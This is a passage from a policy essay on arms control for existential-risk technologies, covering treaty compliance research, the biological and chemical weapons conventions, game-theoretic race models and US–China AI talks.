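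Chayes and Chayes (1993) had taken a more hopeful view in *On Compliance*. They conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a percentage. They also accepted that compliance can be useless. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

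But they thought states often break treaties without deciding to cheat. The wording may be unclear, a government may lack the money or skill to do what it promised, or its economy may change faster than it can adapt. Threats do little to fix such problems, so they favoured settling disputes, giving technical help and making everyone's behaviour easier to see. They also pointed out that ministries work by following rules. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty each month, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who would normally follow the rule.

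The Washington Naval Treaty provides examples for both sides. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the usual 33,000-ton limit for converted ships, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed extra protection against air and submarine attack. That looks like a dispute over wording, but Japan's cruiser *Atago* being 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced does not. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

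Chayes and Chayes have a good answer to the objection that governments sign treaties requiring only what they would have done anyway. They argue that a government often works out what it wants while it negotiates, as its ministries debate with each other and with foreigners. If so, the talks may be why a government wants to do what the treaty requires by the time it signs. A comparison that starts at signing would miss most of the treaty's effect.

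How much each of these explanations matters for existential-risk technologies depends on the danger. Help with paperwork won't stop a rival that is cheating to win a decisive lead. But money and training may achieve more than punishment when the threat is a poorly run pathogen laboratory whose government wants to comply but can't afford to.

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the statistical evidence on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had tried to measure a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers,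 explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

These studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 and an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 both give a Z-statistic of 2. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties had some effect than how large it was.

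Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the researchers found no measurable effect in the intended direction. A few treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to see more child labour, whereas the main trade agreement, GATT, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Selection could also explain some of these results, if governments were more likely to sign when their records were already getting worse.

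Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. It meant that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, especially those with fewer than about five. These findings favour the view of Downs and colleagues, and the transparency result fits poorly with that of Chayes and Chayes, who expected exposure to deter cheating.

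The findings on timing are more favourable to the two lawyers. Effects were largest when researchers measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, matter more than the law that follows. They may be right, but governments also sign treaties after deciding to change course, and effects measured from the signing would then include the results of that earlier decision.

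The synthesis provides little evidence about agreements between rival great powers. It includes only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out SALT, INF and New START. The research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the project began as a study of health, and its examples of policy fields did not include security. But the plan makes the results on enforcement and the number of countries more credible, because the researchers announced those comparisons in advance.

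Poirier and Hoffman say that some of these treaties may lack good studies, so failing to find an effect does not show that there was none. Weapons treaties are especially hard to study this way because violations are secret and nearly every country may be a member, leaving few non-members for comparison. In most treaties, "transparency" means that a government reports on itself, not that a foreign inspector visits its missile factory. The synthesis gives good reason to doubt that signatures alone change much, but individual treaties provide more useful evidence about inspections and dangerous weapons.

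### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It required little of the United States, which had renounced such weapons in 1969, but much more of the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies.

As diplomats were finishing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was preparing to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed the deaths on contaminated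 meat.

American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. The convention let a member complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

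The Biological Weapons Convention's vagueness made cheating easier, since it allows dangerous germs for peaceful purposes without saying how much a country may keep. But neither vagueness nor a lack of money explains the Soviet violation. The norm against germ weapons led Soviet leaders to hide their programme but not to end it. The norm may have made the programme more attractive, because a country gains more from cheating when its rivals comply.

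From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its delegation said the measures would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In December the United States asked to end the talks. Decisions required consensus, so the other members could not adopt the protocol without American consent.

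In late 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members but still no independent body to inspect them (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but nobody checks what they submit. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documentary evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). Russia had taken a similar accusation about laboratories in Ukraine to the UN Security Council in 2022, where only China voted with it. Without inspectors, it is hard to establish whether such accusations are true.

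Members set up a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This was a striking change because the United States had rejected the protocol, but agreeing on what inspectors may see is much harder than announcing an effort.

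Discussions about the Biological Weapons Convention in 2026 were still about fairly basic questions. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research held dialogues on how the convention's members should get scientific advice (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) called for measures that also cover attacks on agriculture and equipment, and risks that AI makes worse.

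A more limited proposal is to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that this would not need a new treaty, because members of the convention could agree that it and a UN Security Council resolution already require screening. The paper argues that a worldwide rule would be better, since one unregulated supplier could serve customers whom every other supplier had refused, but it predicts that consensus will be difficult even on this.

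### What inspection added

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Members declare their weapons and certain factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of which had belonged to Russia and the United States.

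Washington and Moscow would have destroyed some of their chemical weapons even without the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of America's older chemical weapons, and in 1990 the two governments signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention probably deserves more credit for the destruction of the last 5,000 tonnes on each side, and for getting other countries to destroy their stocks.

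Russia and the United States both missed the 2007 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Destroying nerve agents safely was expensive, and Americans who lived near the sites objected to incinerators. Foreign governments helped pay for the work in Russia. These delays were the kind of breach that Chayes and Chayes described, and patience was a better response to them than punishment.

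Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons under threat of force, and patience would have achieved little. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors made sure were destroyed. However, Syria had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia had used its veto in the Security Council to protect the Syrian government.

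A great power has also been accused of using a chemical weapon. In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, Britain blamed Russia, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all the stocks Russia had declared, but they could not rule out that it had more. The convention allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

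Laboratories could test blood from the victims in England, and independent experts could compare the results. Nobody has a similar way to test Medvedev's claim about 300 laboratories, which concerns germ weapons.

The chemical treaty has a better record partly because it has inspectors, but also because chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs many tonnes, while a country that destroys its germs can grow more from a small vial. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. They argue that AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will behave dangerously. Inspectors might therefore achieve less under a treaty on biology or AI than they did for chemical weapons.

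### Bans made without the great powers

Supporters of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines gave up on consensus. Canada and a coalition of campaign groups invited governments that would accept a complete ban, and let the others stay away. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

Some states outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. The United States stopped producing these mines in 1997, and its only known use of them since the 1991 Gulf War was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines left. Campaigners had earlier estimated its stock at 110 million, though that figure may have been wrong. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty helped create a standard that influenced even the United States.

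The American case also shows how hard it is to credit the Mine Ban Treaty with changing what states do. Congress banned landmine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, though it was responding to some of the same campaigners. In 1998 President Clinton said that the United States would join by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives to the mines, but it did not join. A country with air superiority and guided weapons seldom needs landmines, so following the norm meant giving up fairly little.

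Restraint on landmines weakened when forgoing them became riskier. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, had joined the treaty even though Russia had not. For years this put them at little disadvantage, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave.

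The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applies the same method to a weapon that great powers value much more. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. The treaty leaves governments to work out later how to verify that a country has disarmed.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has mostly affected investment and diplomatic language outside its membership. Campaigners credit it with persuading some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. They also see its influence in the G20's November 2022 statement that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". The G20 includes Russia, China and the United States, and the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier. But the statement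 is weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine, and China and India had their own reasons to object.

Public opinion has not been enough to bring Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Jonathan Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog reported in 2020 that about three-quarters of the Japanese people they surveyed wanted Japan to join. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

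Supporters of the treaty can fairly reply that stigma takes time to develop, as Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo suggests. But a government would give up far more by accepting a norm against possession than by observing the taboo against use, because it would also lose its deterrent.

### What would change each side's mind

Norms without verification seem to work best on weapons that governments don't much want or can easily replace. They can end open sales, help officials who already dislike a weapon, and force a determined government to work in secret. Secrecy usually makes a programme more difficult, though the Soviet biological weapons programme became enormous anyway. Inspectors strengthen a norm by letting each government see that its rival's declared weapons are gone and by giving outsiders better evidence when they accuse someone, but neither norms nor inspectors can make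 a great power accept punishment.

Sceptics should reconsider if records showed that a great power gave up a weapon mainly because it feared condemnation, even though its generals still wanted the weapon and could not replace it. Evidence that a state stopped using a weapon that had become less useful would not be enough. It would also count against the sceptics' view if states had abandoned several advanced programmes after joining a treaty with no inspectors or penalties, and neither a change of government nor military need explained it.

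If countries' behaviour followed military need equally closely whether or not they had accepted a norm, advocates of norms would have reason to reconsider. The countries that are leaving the landmine treaty may provide a test. If they use mines as freely as similarly threatened countries that never joined, decades of membership probably changed little. If they still avoid exporting mines, map their minefields and keep civilians out, some of the norm has survived their withdrawal.

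Better statistics on when governments change their behaviour could also help settle the older dispute. If they usually change it before negotiations begin, most of the apparent effect of treaties is selection. If they change it during the talks, Chayes and Chayes have a stronger case, and a treaty may have influenced even a great power that finally refuses to sign it.

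## Does the threat of extinction make cooperation easier?

A technology that could kill everyone should be easier to give up than landmines, because whoever builds it might die too. A government that lays landmines doesn't expect them to destroy its own country. A simple game with invented numbers shows when the fear of extinction is enough to stop two rivals from racing to build such a technology.

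Each government chooses whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 2. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe when one government races, and *q* the higher chance when both do. On average, a lone racer then gets 5(1 − *p*), the other government gets 1(1 − *p*), and two racers get 2(1 − *q*) each.

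| *p* | *q* | Both hold back | You race alone | Your rival races alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Holding back is always best |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Chicken |

When *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, racing is better whatever the rival does, so even a one-in-five chance of extinction leaves the governments in a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each government wants to hold back if the other does. A government should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37.5 percent chance that its rival will. If *q* rises to 0.8, holding back is best even against a rival that races.

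However, more danger doesn't always make cooperation easier. When *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.8, each government wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. This is the game of chicken. Each government wants to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and if both try, they may both end up racing, which is the worst outcome for each.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government, racing alone without a catastrophe is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that racing alone causes extinction, a government gains by racing alone only when *p* is below 0.4, because at 0.4 the expected value of racing is 5 × 0.6 = 3. That limit depends on the payoffs. If holding back means giving up cures and economic growth, mutual restraint might be worth only 2, and a government would then gain by racing alone until *p* reached 0.6. A government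 that hates its rival enough to think being left behind is as bad as extinction will race whenever its rival does, unless *q*, the chance of extinction when both race, is 1.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

Suppose one government believes that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, while its rival believes they are 0.2 and 0.3. The worried government will hold back whatever its rival does, because it thinks joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 80 percent. The confident one expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone and 3 from a deal, so it has no reason to sign.

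The confident government would want a deal if it expected the other to race too, because without a deal it would then get only 1.4. But if the other government is visibly terrified of a race, it cannot easily threaten to join one. The same problem arises in Gan's model of a pause when the risk is high.

A worried government could try to persuade its rival that the danger is real. This is hard if it is also behind in developing the technology, because it would benefit from a slowdown whatever the true risk. Evidence that the rival's own scientists can reproduce should be more convincing than a warning from abroad. The two governments may therefore have to agree that the danger is real before they can agree on what to do.

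### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

Economists have tested whether fear of a shared disaster makes people cooperate. The best-known experiments are about climate change, where crossing some threshold might trigger a sudden catastrophe, such as the collapse of the polar ice sheets. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten contribute money to avoid a threshold. Groups that knew where the threshold was nearly always avoided it, even if they didn't know how much failure would cost them, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where it was.

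In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe it takes to make cooperation fail. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member, including the contributor. If the group contributed too few chips to reach the threshold, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

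The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. The cheap chips could bring a group only to 100, so the students had to decide whether to buy expensive ones. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. The chip is worth buying if

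15/*R* ≥ 0.95

This holds when *R* is at most 15.8, so the theory predicted that groups could cooperate when the threshold was between 145 and 155 (*R* = 10) but not when it was between 140 and 160 (*R* = 20). For a group as a whole, the expensive chips were worth buying even when the range was 100 chips wide. At that width, each chip cost €1, paid the ten members a total of €0.50 and reduced their combined expected losses by €1.50.

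| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. A small increase in uncertainty, from a range of 10 chips to 20, was enough to ruin cooperation and also made the students' promises less reliable. The students weren't entirely selfish, though, since even groups beyond the dividing line contributed more than the predicted zero.

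Barrett describes nature as the enforcer of an agreement when states know where the threshold for catastrophe is, because any state that lets the group do too little to avoid it will suffer as well. When they don't know, states have to punish one another themselves, as members of the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with nonmembers.

### More rounds and an early warning

Each group in Magdeburg made only one real decision, whereas countries negotiate for decades. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a longer game with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

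The ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for the ten that knew only that it was between $0 and $240. The uncertain groups still contributed about $101 each, far more than the $11 that the researchers' model predicted for self-interested players. Uncertainty therefore did less harm than in the single-round game, perhaps because players could see what the others were contributing over several rounds.

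Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 made little difference. When the range was $108 to $132, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rose to 61 percent, though with only ten groups this increase could be due to luck. A total of $132, or $22 each, would have guaranteed safety, but only two of those ten groups contributed that much. Most aimed for about $120, which saved each member $2 but left roughly an even chance of disaster.

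### What poker chips cannot show about states

The theory behind these games gives more reason for hope about avoiding extinction than their results do, because cooperation can survive a wider range of uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If failure had cost each student in Magdeburg €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have been worthwhile even with a range of 100 chips. Extinction is a much larger loss, so governments might cooperate despite great uncertainty about what would cause it. But they may also give up far more than a few euros by holding back, since they could lose a war.

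No laboratory can test this with stakes that resemble either extinction or defeat. The students also had no rivals, so one who kept €10 while others paid gained no power over them. A state that races may want its lead precisely because it weakens another state. The students could not cheat in secret or attack each other. They all believed the experimenter about the threshold and the penalty, whereas governments disagree about whether a threshold exists. Governments also change leaders, and their officials argue among themselves.

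Another difference is that the chips were interchangeable. If one student contributed too little, another could make up the shortfall, much as one country can cut its emissions further when another cuts less. With a dangerous technology, one party's restraint cannot make up for another's lack of it. If one laboratory releases an unstoppable pathogen, extra care by the others cannot undo the release.

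The experiments are still useful because they changed one factor at a time. They show that uncertainty about where the danger begins can ruin cooperation even among people who can talk to each other and have no other quarrel. Rival governments face this uncertainty and several other obstacles to cooperation.

Agreeing on a red line, such as a limit on the size of AI training runs, makes violations easier to recognise, but it does not by itself have the same effect as a known threshold. The students feared the threshold because crossing it automatically cost them money. A government that crosses an agreed line loses nothing unless other governments punish it or the line happens to mark the real danger.

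### How much safety to give up in a race

The game at the start of this section treats the risk as fixed, but governments can usually choose how carefully to work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

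Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ* (mu). A large *μ* means differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team hates to lose. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

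*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so any higher result counts as full safety. With two bitter enemies and *μ* at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If their enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. With five bitter enemies instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The teams take these risks because they are afraid of losing, even though they know exactly how dangerous their choices are.

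### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also let the teams learn more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, enmity = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, enmity = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
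| Five teams, *μ* = 2, enmity = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team usually wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, how cautious the leader is depends on its lead over the second team. If the two are nearly level, the leader abandons almost all its precautions to stay ahead, however capable both are. In the second row, where the teams dislike each other less and skill matters less, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

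This model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and measure this with a number, *m*. If one state's score is *d* higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98 percent chance when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

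Adding luck also changes the conclusion about information. In their main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a fairly weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races are less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which methods will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness would be useful early on and dangerous later.

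### Missiles, Sputnik and the bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races, including the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had only four. On this reading, honest information would have prevented a dangerous buildup.

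Fear of being behind may have started the programme, but it doesn't explain why the programme continued. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

The paper's example of the opposite effect is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up once the Soviet lead was public and looked small. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race, but it is an odd example of a close contest because both superpowers were decades ahead of it. These few cases were all chosen to illustrate the model, so they show that the effects are plausible but not how common they are.

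The first atomic bomb shows how ignorance can make people take risks. American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained nervous until the test was over.

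In their working paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model and reach more pessimistic results. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states invest less in safety because each benefits less from its own precautions. If democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do, they take more precautions when racing each other, but a democracy racing an autocracy cuts some of those precautions to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with states that are behind, or paying them to stay out of the race.

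Neither model includes agreements, under which states can also use information about a rival to make their own restraint depend on the rival's. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with building trust. But an inspection that revealed a rival's latest AI results might start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Inspectors therefore need to show that a rival is keeping its promise without revealing how close it is to winning, which is roughly what the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did.

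### Two kinds of failure

The games and models mostly describe mutual restraint, Barrett's term in *Why Cooperate?* for cases in which states agree on what they ought not to do. He distinguishes this from a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the states that contribute least. AI Impacts (2016) lists non-proliferation, nuclear test bans and bans on biotechnology research as examples of mutual restraint, and disease eradication and the security of nuclear materials as weakest-link problems.

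Deliberate violations and carelessness need different remedies because the motives differ. A state that breaks an agreement on mutual restraint usually hopes to gain something, so the others need inspections and a credible threat to respond. The state with the weakest safeguards often gains nothing from its carelessness, so helping it usually works better than threatening it.

Suppose 49 laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of releasing a pandemic germ, and a fiftieth has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one release in a year is about 9.5 percent. Halving the risk at all 49 safer laboratories lowers it to 7.3 percent, but making the fiftieth as safe as the rest lowers it to 4.9 percent.

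### Four technologies compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private military gain | High, mainly from deterrence | Limited, because a germ may infect the side that uses it | Very low, because no country could easily protect itself | Possibly enormous |
| Shared hazard | A catastrophic war, though extinction is unproven | A pandemic, from an attack or an accident | Deadly infections in people, animals and plants | Disputed, but possibly extinction if people lose control |
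| Capable actors | Nine armed states and several that could join them | Many laboratories, and more each year | None yet | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese, with others following |
| Observability | Good for silos and tests, poor for stored warheads | Poor, because the work looks like medicine | Fairly good while scientists publish openly, poor afterwards | Good for large data centres, poor for algorithms and copied models |
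| Main problem | Mutual restraint | Weakest link | Weakest link | Mutual restraint now, increasingly weakest link |

Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they badly want what the weapons give them. This favours agreements among those states that limit the weapons, allow inspections and give some protection to each side's ability to retaliate. But a thief needs only one badly guarded store of enriched uranium, so rules on guarding it should cover every country that has any.

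**Engineered pathogens** offer a great power less to gain, but the Soviet programme shows that a government may want them anyway, so rivals still need some way to restrain each other. Accidents are a danger even when no government wants a weapon. The influenza epidemic of 1977 probably came from a laboratory, and a study that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite found about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work in American high-security laboratories. At that rate, 2,000 full-time workers would have about 20 infections a year, though few would start an outbreak. The risk of accidents is a reason to adopt universal safety standards and to fund laboratories that cannot afford to meet them.

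**Mirror life** means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards making such a bacterium, warned in the journal *Science* that it might evade immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

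Mirror life should be the easiest of the four for rivals to give up. Suppose that building it alone were worth 2 to a government instead of 5, even if no accident happened. Mutual restraint would still be worth 3, so neither government would want to build it while the other held back, whatever *p* was. The remaining danger would come from a laboratory that doubts the warnings or a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. A universal ban therefore suits mirror life, and most governments would lose little by joining. Research funders could refuse to pay for such work, and suppliers could watch for orders of the parts it would need. The ban would have to allow individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs.

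**Advanced AI** is the hardest to classify, because governments disagree about how much they could gain from it and how dangerous it is. Leaders who think the gain is large and the chance of losing control is small are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their own scientists believe they are in a stag hunt. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, which makes an agreement between the United States and China with inspections of large data centres more feasible.

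That agreement would become less adequate as dangerous systems became cheaper to build. Suppose one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each capable developer independently has a 90 percent chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 81 percent with two developers, 39 percent with nine, and about half of 1 percent with fifty.

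## What the US–China talks and the UN process on AI have produced

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2023. Over the same period, most of the world's governments have taken part in wider talks at the UN and at a series of summits. Neither track has limited what AI anyone may build. They can still be compared by who joined, what the members promised, whether those promises were written down and can be checked, and how behavior changed afterwards.

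### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had been, while Washington treated them as specialist work on managing risk.

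Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of this period as modest. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted at the time that a Chinese summary of talks in August 2024 pointed to a second round. That round did not take place under Biden. More than two years passed without official talks on AI, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

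The clearest result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States did not have to change its policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted the same one in 2022. Neither side can verify the other's compliance. A president who launched missiles because of a computer's warning of an attack would still be keeping the promise, even if he had three minutes to decide and no way to check the warning.

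### Runaway agents give the talks a subject

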